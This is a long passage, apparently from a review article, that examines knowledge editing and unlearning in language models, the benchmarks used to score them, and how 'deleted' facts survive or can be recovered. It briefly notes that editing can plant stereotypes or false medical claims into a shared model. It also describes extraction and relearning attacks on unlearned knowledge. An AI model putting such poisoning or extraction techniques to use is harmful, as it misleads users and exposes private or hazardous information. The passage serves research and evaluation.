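The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column multiplied by one row. The formula gives the W' that maps the key k exactly to v and, within that constraint, fits all the older pairs of keys and values as closely as possible. If V holds the older values, the best fit without the new fact satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the requirement W'k = v changes this to W'C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W' − W)C = Λkᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The requirement W'k = v then determines Λ.

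For example, suppose W and C are both the 2×2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The identity matrix leaves k unchanged, so the old value at k is (1, 0) and the gap is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The new matrix W' has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
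| (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1.24) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The edit maps its own key, k, to the new value and leaves the output for a key orthogonal to k unchanged. The output for any key in between changes, and the change grows with that key's overlap with k. If the Eiffel Tower's key overlapped with the Space Needle's, an edit to the Space Needle would also disturb the information the model stores about the Eiffel Tower.

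C reduces this damage when ordinary text uses some directions more than others. Suppose that k is (1, 1) and that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so keys in the second direction matter a hundred times as much. The value at (0, 1) then moves by about 1% of the gap, compared with 50% if C were the identity. But the value at (1, 0), a direction that text rarely uses, moves by 99% of the gap. A later method, AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions that the protected keys don't use at all. In this two-dimensional example, protecting both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) would leave no such direction, but a real layer has thousands of dimensions.

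The formula also works only if C has an inverse. Yao and colleagues found that ROME made the intended change in 99.8% of cases on GPT-NeoX-20B but in only 36.9% on OPT-13B, and they attribute the lower rate to a matrix in OPT-13B that has no inverse.

### How well ROME works, and whether it needs tracing

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new object was more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, it remained more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Plain fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited sentence, but the old object remained more likely for similar subjects in only 40.4% of cases.

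The edit also affected longer texts. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text saying that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. These details were consistent with the new field but fabricated. The model still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

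ROME edits only one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands at once by adding the new key-value pairs to the same kind of least-squares problem and spreading the change over several layers. MEMIT fits each new value only approximately, whereas ROME fits its single value exactly.

Later findings weaken the link between locating a fact and editing it. According to *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, researchers usually identify suitable layers once for each model design and reuse them for every edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with the success of edits, fact by fact. After accounting for which layer was edited, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. Tracing may therefore show where a model processes subjects in general, but not where it keeps a particular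 fact. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that location methods tend to pick out areas related to the subject instead of the whole fact.

### Five taxonomies

The five surveys mostly cover the same methods but classify them differently. The most recent, *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025), keeps the usual division by technique and adds a second by type of knowledge.

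| Survey | Main categories | SERAC | MEND | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Methods that preserve the parameters; methods that modify them | Preserve: memory | Modify: meta-learning | Modify: locate-then-edit |
| Wang and colleagues | External memorization; global optimization; local modification | External memorization | Global optimization | Local modification |
| Mazzia and colleagues | Regularization; meta-learning; direct model editing; architectural strategies | Architectural strategies | Meta-learning | Direct model editing |
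| Zhang and colleagues | Recognition; association; mastery | Recognition | Mastery | Mastery |
| Salehoof and colleagues | Mechanism, as in Yao and colleagues; type of knowledge | Preserve: memory | Modify: hypernetwork | Modify: locate-then-edit |

Yao and colleagues' division is the simplest and probably the most useful. A method that preserves the parameters can't remove anything from them, so a reader who wants deletion can rule out half the field. The division also partly predicts how well methods handle a long series of edits. In their experiments, SERAC and T-Patcher, which adds a neuron for each mistake, were generally stable. ROME did well for ten consecutive edits but had deteriorated by a hundred.

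Wang and colleagues' "global" category is less exact. They describe it as updating all of a model's parameters, but it includes MEND, which according to Zhang and colleagues edits only feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues also discuss ROME twice under local modification, once for its update and once for causal tracing. Mazzia and colleagues cover neural networks generally, including image classifiers, which helps explain why they treat regularization, meaning constraints on ordinary fine-tuning, as a separate family.

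Zhang and colleagues borrow their categories from theories of human learning. A model "recognises" a fact in its prompt, "associates" it when a module adds it to the model's activations, and "masters" it when an edit changes the parameters. The comparison is easy to remember, but "mastery" suggests that the edit succeeded. ROME and MEND both count as mastery because they change the parameters, whether or not the model can reason with the new fact.

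Salehoof and colleagues add five types of knowledge, which are factual, temporal, conceptual, commonsense and social. These distinctions are useful because a method that works for one type can fail for another. For instance, ROME and MEMIT can change a model's definition of a concept, but the change often doesn't carry over to instances of that concept. In one benchmark, putting the new definition in the prompt worked better. Commonsense knowledge also seems to be spread over attention and feed-forward layers, so editing a single matrix doesn't suit it well.

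Facts that change over time complicate the definition of an edit. The United States has had different presidents in different years, so one subject and relation can have several correct objects. *PRISM Edit* (2026) argues that standard editing wrongly assumes there is only one. Based on causal tracing, it concludes that a model first retrieves the subject without regard to time, then adjusts the result for the date in later layers. A good edit to a time-dependent fact has to add the new object, such as a new president, while keeping the old one as history.

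### Is erasing a kind of editing?

Zhang and colleagues list three editing operations: inserting a fact, modifying it and erasing it. They write erasure as k → ∅, where k is a piece of knowledge and ∅ represents its absence. However, their general condition for an edit requires only that the model's response to k change and everything else stay the same. If the erased fact were a woman's birthday, a model could meet this condition by giving a wrong date or by refusing to answer. The erasure formula doesn't specify how the model should respond after the fact is erased, or how to verify that the fact is gone.

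Wang and colleagues exclude unlearning from their definition of editing, but their taxonomy includes F-Learning, which uses task arithmetic to try to remove outdated facts before teaching new ones, and DEPN, which targets private information. Unlearning surveys also classify task arithmetic and DEPN as unlearning methods.

Ren and colleagues use "model editing" as a heading within unlearning, but task arithmetic is the only technique under it. Their taxonomy has no separate category for edits like ROME's. Using ROME to replace a woman's birthday would presumably count as suppression, like training on wrong answers, but someone who read only the heading could easily conclude that editing removes knowledge. Yoon and colleagues avoid that confusion by treating editing separately from unlearning.

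Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, go furthest in joining the two fields. They describe editing and unlearning as one problem:

minimise over θ': L_task(Q⁺) + λ₁ · L_pres(Q⁻) + λ₂ · R(θ', θ)

Q⁺ is the set of questions whose answers should change, and L_task measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. Q⁻ is the set of questions whose answers should stay the same, and L_pres measures how far those answers have moved. R penalises large changes between the old parameters θ and the new θ', and the two λs weight the penalties. The desired answer is the new fact when editing, and a distribution that favours no particular fact when unlearning.

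The formula fairly describes how many methods work and makes them easier to compare. But it doesn't reward removing the old fact, because the first two terms concern only the model's answers and the third favours small changes to the parameters. A neutral distribution may also differ from what the retrained reference would give, as with Sun and colleagues' equal probabilities.

Luo and colleagues' experiments depart even further from erasure. They trained the unlearning method to keep the replacement fact, which they consider closer to real use, so the experiments compare two ways of redirecting an answer. Across 13 models, they report that editing tends to alter related facts by accident, whereas unlearning tends not to spread far enough and rarely removes its target completely. In answers to open-ended questions, forgetting was incomplete in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning,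 while unwanted spreading occurred in 35% and 15%, respectively.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, editing reached 25% accuracy on the updated facts after ten examples, and unlearning reached 16.7%. The questions had four options, so guessing would also score 25%.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025) instead edits the model to respond with a refusal, which gives unlearning researchers a useful baseline. A refusal also avoids giving false information about a real person, such as a wrong birthday, but the true birthday may still be stored in the model.

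### Why the old answer can survive

In the two-dimensional example, the edit destroys the old value. Nothing in W' depends on it, so nobody could work out from W' alone that the key (1, 0) used to give (1, 0). But a language model has other matrices besides W. Meng and colleagues' tracing suggests that several layers contribute to an answer, and ROME edits one of them. The new value only has to outweigh whatever the other layers still supply.

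The edit also changes the fact in only one direction, from the subject to the detail associated with it. ROME computes its key from the subject, and Meng and colleagues found that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark. Likewise, a developer could replace the woman's birthday, and the model could still name her when asked who was born on the original date.

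Even for the edited question, an edit can count as successful without removing the old answer. Meng and colleagues' main score only requires the new object to be more likely than the old one, so "Seattle" could remain the second most likely answer. That is harmless when the aim is to correct a fact, but an attacker who can make several guesses may need only a short list of likely answers. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) tested this kind of attack. The paper describes editing as the most promising way to delete sensitive facts, but in some experiments "deleted" facts could still be extracted up to 89% of the time, with a small number of guesses that the attacker could check. That rate should also be compared with a control, since a few guesses are often enough when a question has few plausible answers.

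Someone who has the parameters may be able to undo the edit itself, although Zhang and colleagues write that changes to the parameters "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to the model's weights". They are right that there is no separate module to leave out. But any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces sorted by size, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) found signs that the edit is in the largest few. Removing the largest pieces helped restore the model's original outputs.

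*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) makes the reversal more precise. The experiments made 100 edits to each of three models, GPT-2 XL, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, and then reversed either one chosen edit or 50 together. In most settings, the reversed facts matched the intended result nearly as often as in a reference model, and about as often as when the facts were edited again.

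The earlier of these papers suggests that the edited matrix may still encode the old object. This is possible because a subject's key varies with the surrounding text, and ROME sets the value exactly only at the average key. But the old answer could also have come from layers that the edit never touched, once nothing outweighed their contribution. The difference matters to researchers studying where models store facts, but a person whose birthday the model reveals is no better off either way.

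## What counts as success in the two literatures

The usual editing tests mostly check whether the model gives the new answer, so an edit can get a perfect score while the old answer remains in the model. Unlearning researchers measure more than that, but a model can score well on many of their tests simply by not giving the old answer. Surveys repeat these scores, so a flaw in a popular test can affect what researchers across a field believe about its methods.

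### The two lists of criteria

Editing researchers usually judge an edit by four criteria. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) list them in *The Mirage of Model Editing* and refer readers to Yao and colleagues' 2023 survey for the details. For an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, they are:

- Reliability, or efficacy: the share of edited questions that the model answers with the new fact.
- Generality: the same share for rewordings, such as "In which city would I find the Space Needle?"
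- Locality: the share of unrelated questions, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, that the model still answers as expected.
- Portability: the share of questions it gets right that depend on the new fact, such as which country the Space Needle is in.

The measures behind these names vary in strictness. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) count an edit as reliable only if the new answer is the model's most likely answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) notes that earlier work typically required only that the new answer be more likely than the old one. Suppose an edit is meant to change the model's answer for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, and the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 3%, "Seattle" 2% and "Chicago" 40%. The looser measure counts this as a success, although the model's most likely answer is Chicago.

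Unlearning researchers commonly use five criteria:

- Forget quality: how closely the model's behaviour on the forget set matches that of the retrained reference. Many papers instead measure how badly the model answers questions about the forget set.
- Utility: accuracy on the retain set and on general tests such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- Privacy leakage: how well an attacker can tell that the forget set was in the training data. The usual measure is the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten text above a random text the model never saw. A value of 0.5 means the attack is no better than guessing.
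- Robustness: how much knowledge comes back in recovery tests.
- Efficiency: the computing time, memory and storage that the method needs.

| Question | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the target change? | Reliability | Forget quality |
| Does the change hold when the wording changes? | Generality | Usually part of robustness |
| Did everything else stay the same? | Locality | Utility, sometimes with questions on neighbouring facts |
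| Did the facts that depend on it change too? | Portability | Only in some newer tests |
| Can an attacker detect the old data? | Not a standard criterion | Privacy leakage |
| Can the old knowledge come back? | Not a standard criterion | Robustness |

The four editing criteria do not include a recovery test. That is reasonable for a simple correction, but an edit meant to delete someone's birthday could meet all four and still leave the birthday easy to recover.

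### Four unlearning benchmarks

Yoon and colleagues examined four widely used benchmarks and asked which of them compare the unlearned model with a retrained one:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Main measure of forgetting | Retrained reference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Some of 200 invented authors | Relative probability of right and wrong answers | Yes |
| MUSE | Books and news articles | Overlap with the original text and answers; privacy leakage | Only for privacy leakage |
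| RWKU | 200 real celebrities | Answers to several kinds of question, including adversarial ones | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

TOFU's measure of forget quality starts from a truth ratio, which researchers calculate for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

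The probabilities are adjusted for answer length. A model trained on text about an author might give the right birthplace a probability of 40% and the wrong ones an average of 2%, for a ratio of 0.05. A model that was never trained on such text should give them similar probabilities, so its ratio would be near 1. Researchers then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This directly tests whether the unlearned model resembles the retrained one, but only in the probabilities of chosen answers. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU's questions but dropped the retrained model, and judged forgetting by whether the right answer stopped appearing.

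MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one when it measures privacy leakage, but not when it measures memorised text and knowledge. For those, it treats less overlap with the original text or the correct answer as better.

RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model because neither has a complete forget set. RWKU names a celebrity and leaves the developer to find or generate text about that person. The model must also keep its knowledge of "neighbouring" subjects, which may share facts with the celebrity. According to Thaker and colleagues, the methods tested in RWKU could not do well on both the questions about the celebrity and the questions about the neighbouring subjects. Perhaps no method could, if the right answers to the neighbouring questions depend on what the model has to forget.

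Scores also depend on how researchers combine the criteria. Xu and colleagues' September 2026 survey discusses OpenUnlearning, a framework for comparing methods on TOFU under matched conditions. Gradient difference strongly suppressed the forgotten answers but did badly on privacy because the resulting model differed from the retrained reference. Leaving privacy out of the overall score reversed the ranking in favour of gradient difference. A survey that reports only "best on TOFU" therefore omits whether the score included privacy, which determined the ranking in this comparison.

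### When a refusal scores better than retraining

Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model can get part of a forgotten answer right, while a model that refuses every question gets nothing right. If lower scores mean better forgetting, the refusing model ranks higher, even though it behaves less like the retrained model, which is the reference.

Thaker and colleagues published answers that make this easy to check. They asked a retrained model about Nikolai Abilov, an invented author it had never read about. It didn't name him, and it incorrectly replied that the author born in Astana on the date in question "is renowned for his contributions to the genre of Historical Fiction". An unlearned model replied, "I'm not sure I can help with that."

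A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. TOFU's correct answer has 23 words, and the retrained model's reply shares seven of them in order: "the", "author", "born", "on", "is", "the" and "genre". The reply's score is the fraction of the correct answer's words that it shares, 7/23 or about 0.30. The refusal shares none and scores zero.

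Every shared word is ordinary English or comes from the question, so none of the 0.30 reflects information about Abilov. Trying to lower it further would train the model to avoid the words in the reference. The metric could also miss a real leak, since an answer containing little more than his name would match only two of the 23 words.

### Solving the benchmark without unlearning

In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues call benchmarks weak measures of progress. They examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 on a public reading list. In 82%, researchers tested models on separate forget and retain questions. Almost half used at least one of five popular benchmarks, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The list may not represent the whole field, but these figures suggest that a few benchmarks had a great deal of influence.

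TOFU has a trivial solution. Each question-and-answer pair is about one author and almost always includes the author's full name. Thaker and colleagues therefore added a filter, without changing the model, that searched the question and answer for names on the forget list and replaced the answer with an apology if it found one. The filter was perfect when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. At 10%, it caught 99.7% of the forget questions, missing one pair that gave only a surname. It never blocked a retained answer.

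This filter fails TOFU's original definition of forgetting because it doesn't match the retrained reference, but it does very well under the simplified scoring that Yoon and colleagues criticise. It would be much less useful for a real person, whom people might identify by a nickname, a job or a family relationship.

ECO, which corrupts a question after a classifier flags it, benefited from a different accident. Its classifier was trained on WMDP's test questions instead of the text that the benchmark provides for unlearning. The testing software put a line naming the topic before each question, and the names of the harmless topics generally contained the word "college" while those of the hazardous ones didn't. The classifier learned to detect that word and sorted the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

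Their paired questions and altered multiple-choice options also showed that a model can do well just by telling forget questions from retain questions. Some newer benchmarks make this harder. DUSK, for example, uses documents with overlapping content, so the model has to forget what is unique to one document and keep what others also contain.

The papers that introduced these benchmarks included warnings about their limits. According to the WMDP paper, using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that evaluated unlearning only on WMDP. They recommend that benchmarks include unseen questions in new formats, and that researchers state what kind of attacker a method should withstand. They also want more work on methods with proofs, though they acknowledge that existing proofs mostly apply to simpler or fine-tuned models.

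### How editing scores became inflated

Editing papers often report success rates close to 100%. Yang and colleagues tested whether those rates hold when an edited model answers questions in the ordinary way. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% success on Llama 2, compared with about 96% under the usual test.

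The questions themselves weren't the main reason for the drop, because the average score across three models also fell on other datasets when Yang and colleagues changed only the way they tested. It fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older dataset that editing researchers often use, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts.

One cause is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model's first prediction is "Albert". The tester records an error but continues from "Wilhelm", after which "Conrad" and "Röntgen" are easy to predict. The model scores 67%, with two words right out of three, although on its own it would have answered "Albert Einstein".

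The usual test also cuts off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. This hides anything the model would have added, such as a false statement or the same name again and again. On Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of each practice separately. These are the results for ROME, the method that rewrites a single matrix:

| Change to the test | Without task instructions | With task instructions |
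|---|---|---|
| Model continues from its own words instead of the correct ones | 98.5% → 96.7% | 93.0% → 85.1% |
| Model decides when to stop instead of being cut off | 95.4% → 47.8% | 78.3% → 55.6% |

The rows use different scoring, so only the changes within each row are comparable. For ROME, the cut-off inflated the score far more than teacher forcing did, although teacher forcing has received much of the attention. Which of the two inflates the score more can depend on the method. With task instructions, GRACE, which stores edits outside the original parameters, lost almost all of its score when teacher forcing was removed and the model had to continue from its own words.

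Despite the drop to 38.5%, the other edits may still have stored something. A model that answers "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" has evidently learned the name but not when to stop. The lower score is right for somebody who wants to use the model, since such answers make it a poor product, but it may be too pessimistic as a measure of whether the fact is in the model.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time, editing methods averaged only about 9% success on QAEdit. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, and most other methods were close to zero. Yang and colleagues retested earlier edits while making new ones with MEMIT and found that the later edits had damaged them.

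### Locality tests that miss the damage

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the other half of the usual claim, that an edit leaves unrelated knowledge unchanged. Researchers normally test this by asking the edited model unrelated questions and comparing its answers with those in a dataset. The test works only if the model gave the dataset's answers before the edit. When Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, only about 33% of its answers matched the dataset's.

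The usual score, which uses teacher forcing, was similar for questions the unedited model could answer (40.6%) and those it couldn't (37.6%), presumably because many words are easy to guess once the tester has supplied the start of the answer. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the model's locality score on ZsRE even rose, from 38.6% to 43.3%. An unedited model has by definition preserved all its own knowledge, so no edited model should score higher.

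Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its own earlier behaviour:

overlap = number of words in both top-k lists ÷ k

Here each list contains the k words that one version of the model ranks as most likely to come right after the question. The measure can be computed without a correct answer, and an unedited model always scores 100%.

One experiment tested which scores respond to damage by varying a MEMIT setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. Reducing the protection by a factor of 10,000 lowered the usual score, which compares old and new answers, only from 89.7% to 87.1% on a version of CounterFact. The same change lowered the share of questions with an unchanged top word from 95.4% to 74.1%. Rankings of ten editing methods by the usual scores also barely agreed between the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.10, compared with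 0.82 for the new measures.

The new measure covers only the first word after the question, so it counts a harmless change from "The" to "It" as a change in behaviour and may miss a false statement later in the answer. It is better than the old score at detecting that something changed, but somebody still has to read the answers to find out what.

### Edits that fail in another format

Gu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL 2026 conference, asked whether edited models would choose the new fact when they also saw the old one. They made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of three recent methods. They then offered the model its original answer and the new answer, sometimes with an option to say that it was uncertain. The table gives the percentage of new answers under four kinds of test:

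| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester supplies the correct earlier words | 45.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.9 |
| Model writes its own answer | 18.1 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 |
| Model chooses from a list | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Model chooses after reading a passage that supports the old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |

Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when an edited model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it from a list. This was common with RLEdit and UltraEdit, whose models chose the new answer only slightly more often than the unedited model did, though elsewhere in the paper Gu and colleagues describe them as doing worse than the unedited model. AlphaEdit did much better, but a passage supporting the old answer still switched most of its choices back to that answer.

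Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits did not overwrite the model's internal beliefs. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because choosing from a list is also a form of output. It is safer to conclude that many edits work for one kind of question but not another. Sun and colleagues' example of the historian's birthplace shows the same pattern in unlearning.

Editing the same facts again worked less well. Gu and colleagues replaced the new answers with false ones and then tried to restore the new answers. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answers 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% of the time after the restoration. A developer who has to update the same fact repeatedly can't assume that each edit will work as well as the one before.

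Other tests found similar problems. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* negated the questions so that the edited answer became wrong, and concluded that most of the apparent gains came from shortcuts. For instance, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris might say "Paris" when asked where the tower is not. Xie, Cao and colleagues found in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* that models with near-perfect scores on the usual measures still tended to produce the original fact. The AI company Anthropic has proposed a stricter test called belief depth, which checks whether a model uses an edited fact when reasoning about distantly related topics, maintains it when another model argues against it, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge.

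### Did the editing surveys pass on the inflated scores?

The usual test of model editing supplies the model with words from the correct answer and shortens its output. Yang and colleagues attribute this procedure partly to Yao and colleagues' 2023 survey, which ran its own experiments. The procedure therefore presumably raised the success rates that the survey reported for methods such as ROME, which were high. Readers could easily mistake these rates for how often edited models would answer correctly in use.

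The survey's test procedure probably had more influence than any one score. Later researchers had a reason to keep the same test, because they needed to compare their results with earlier ones. The survey's definitions have held up better than its procedure. Yang and colleagues still use reliability, generality and locality, but object mainly to how researchers measured them.

Four of the five editing surveys date from 2023 or early 2024, before this criticism appeared, so they could not have covered it. They could still have explained that the tester supplied part of the answer. A survey that copied high scores from the original papers would have repeated the inflation, even if it ran no experiments.

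### Six kinds of evidence

Xu and colleagues' September 2026 survey offers a way to prevent one good score from standing in for all the others. They ask for separate evidence on six dimensions:

- Efficacy: how much influence the target still has.
- Specificity: whether unrelated information has stayed the same, especially information close to the target.
- Utility: whether the model can still do its other work.
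- Robustness: whether the target stays gone under attack.
- Persistence: whether it stays gone after later updates and use.
- Completeness: whether the tests covered every place from which the target could return.

Efficacy and utility appear in both literatures. Specificity is close to locality, and it needs a separate measure from utility because a high average on general questions can hide damage to a small neighbouring subject. Persistence and completeness are the least developed. In the selected studies that Xu and colleagues compared, researchers widely tested efficacy and utility but seldom rechecked earlier deletions or listed all the routes by which the information could return.

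For completeness, they suggest reporting two fractions:

tested coverage = weight of the routes tested ÷ weight of all routes listed

passed coverage = weight of the routes tested and passed ÷ weight of all routes listed

Suppose a chatbot could reveal a woman's birthday from its parameters, its search index, its notes about her or its store of saved answers, and that these four routes count equally. If the developer tests three and finds the date in one, tested coverage is 75% and passed coverage is 50%. The developer could easily inflate both figures by splitting a route that passed into several smaller ones, and neither figure accounts for a route that nobody thought to list.

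### How a cleaned model gets the information back

A chatbot is often more than a model. It may also search a company's documents, keep notes about its users and save answers for reuse. If a developer removes the woman's birthday from the model's parameters but leaves it in the search index, the system can put the date back into the model's prompt the next time someone asks. Xu and colleagues call this split forgetting, because the target is deleted in one place but still exposed in another.

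Deleting the original record may not be enough either. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which auditors planted made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories, then tried to extract them from an assistant's memory. When the auditors deleted only the original messages, the leakage score in the worst-affected part of the memory was still 0.20 with the model Gemma 3 12B, because summaries of the messages had survived. Making new summaries lowered the score to 0.11. Only removing or redacting the information everywhere in the memory lowered it to zero, and the auditors didn't test whether later use could restore the information.

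The SBU method deletes information from both a model and its memory. In a test on medical questions, searches of the memory no longer found any of the deleted items, yet the system still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the model might have learned the same medicine from other sources. Comparing it with a model that had never learned the deleted items would help determine whether the deletion failed.

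A company may not control every copy of a record it tries to delete. An outside service can acknowledge a deletion request without carrying it out, and a disconnected copy of a database can restore the record when it reconnects. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers report such copies as unresolved instead of leaving them out of their deletion claims. They found no study that tested removal across a model's plans, tool outputs, shared memory and independent agents together.

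### Testing one published claim

*The WMDP Benchmark* reported that RMU reduced the hazardous knowledge of the open model Zephyr-7B while largely preserving its general ability. The six dimensions make it easier to see how far the evidence supports that claim. The scores before and after unlearning are the benchmark's own, as Thaker and colleagues reproduce them:

| Dimension | Evidence | Assessment |
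|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and cybersecurity from 44.0% to 28.2%; chemistry stayed at 45.8% | Good for two subjects, if answers to multiple-choice questions are the measure |
| Specificity | Virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9% and computer security from 65.0% to 45.0%; college biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2% | Poor for the closest harmless subjects |
| Utility | The average on MMLU fell from 58.1% to 57.1% | Good |
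| Robustness | Łucki and colleagues later restored most of the biology score with brief training on a few unrelated examples | Poor |
| Persistence | The original study retested cybersecurity after further training on the forget set | Limited, because nobody followed the model through later updates and ordinary use |
| Completeness | Xu and colleagues found no list of the routes by which the knowledge could return | Not established |

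The MMLU average would have hidden the damage to virology, where the model ended up close to the 25% that guessing gives, and the efficacy scores would have hidden how easily the biology knowledge returned. The evidence indicates that RMU made one model much worse at multiple-choice questions on two hazardous subjects, with little loss of general knowledge but a large loss in some neighbouring subjects. A developer who puts the same model into a chatbot with web search would have to test it again, because the search tool could supply the information that the model no longer gives.

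## Editing as a safety tool and as a risk

Reviews of knowledge editing recommend it for making models safer as well as keeping them up to date. A developer could edit a model so that it stops repeating a stereotype or a false medical claim. Someone else could use the same method to insert either, then share the edited model online. The reviews describe the protective use in much more detail than the harmful one.

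### Safety uses in the surveys

In their 2024 review, Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe model edits meant to reduce toxic language, social bias and privacy leaks. To reduce toxic language, Geva and colleagues explored removing harmful words from individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warn that such methods mostly work word by word, so a model that can no longer say "bomb" also can't warn people against building one. To reduce bias, the DAMA method looks for the part of a model's representations that carries stereotypes and edits the feed-forward layers accordingly. It reportedly reduced gender bias on two benchmarks without harming unrelated tasks.

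Salehoof and colleagues cover three newer methods in their August 2025 survey:

- BiasEdit trains an editor network, based on MEND, to make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely. An ideal model prefers the stereotype 50% of the time.
- FAST deals with a side effect of such equalising, which can teach a model that "mom" and "dad" are biologically the same. It adds a small module at the layer most responsible for a bias, and its tests check that ordinary facts survive.
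- DINM compares the model's activations for a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, finds the layer where they differ most, and retrains only the feed-forward part of that layer. Its tests include new questions and new attack prompts.

The evidence comes from the papers that introduced these methods, since Salehoof and colleagues ran no experiments. Neither survey gives a number of edits for its methods against bias and toxicity. A count would not always mean much, because DINM, for example, changes how a whole layer behaves instead of changing one fact. The evidence that editing can remove private data is weaker, since attackers have extracted facts that an edit was supposed to delete.

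Salehoof and colleagues reprint scores from Yao and colleagues' 2023 survey for how well editing methods correct false beliefs, including 99.18% reliability for ROME on one model. They don't mention that this kind of test gives the model part of the answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues cite a more practical result, in which the MedEdit method raised accuracy on medical questions from 44.46% to 48.54%.

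### What repeated edits do to a model

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually test each edit and undo it before making the next, but they left their own edits in place. Llama 2 7B lost little general knowledge after 20 ROME edits, but its MMLU score fell from 45.9% to 27.0% after 50 and to almost zero after 100. With MEND, the model held up for 1,000 edits. After 10,000 edits with methods such as ROME and MEMIT, models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

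The paper also reports that a few dozen edits can weaken a model's safety. Its evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it can recognise hateful ones. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct with ROME:

| Number of edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 39.2% | 49.0% |
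| 20 | 53.1% | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 41.2% | 26.4% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 18.8% | 28.3% | 52.5% |

The drop in TruthfulQA is large, but MMLU fell as well, so the model was losing its abilities in general. ToxiGen has only two possible answers, and the unedited model did no better than guessing. The best ToxiGen score came after 100 edits, when the model was close to useless. Neither TruthfulQA nor ToxiGen asks the model for anything harmful, so the results don't show whether it would still refuse such requests. The damage also depended on the editing method. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B Chat fell from 30.2% to 25.0% after 50 ROME edits, but only to 29.4% after 50 MEND edits.

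Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer fewer side effects, but some of their results suggest the opposite. After ten ROME edits, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 25.5% on MMLU, almost the same as before editing, while the 12-billion-parameter model scored 2.6%.

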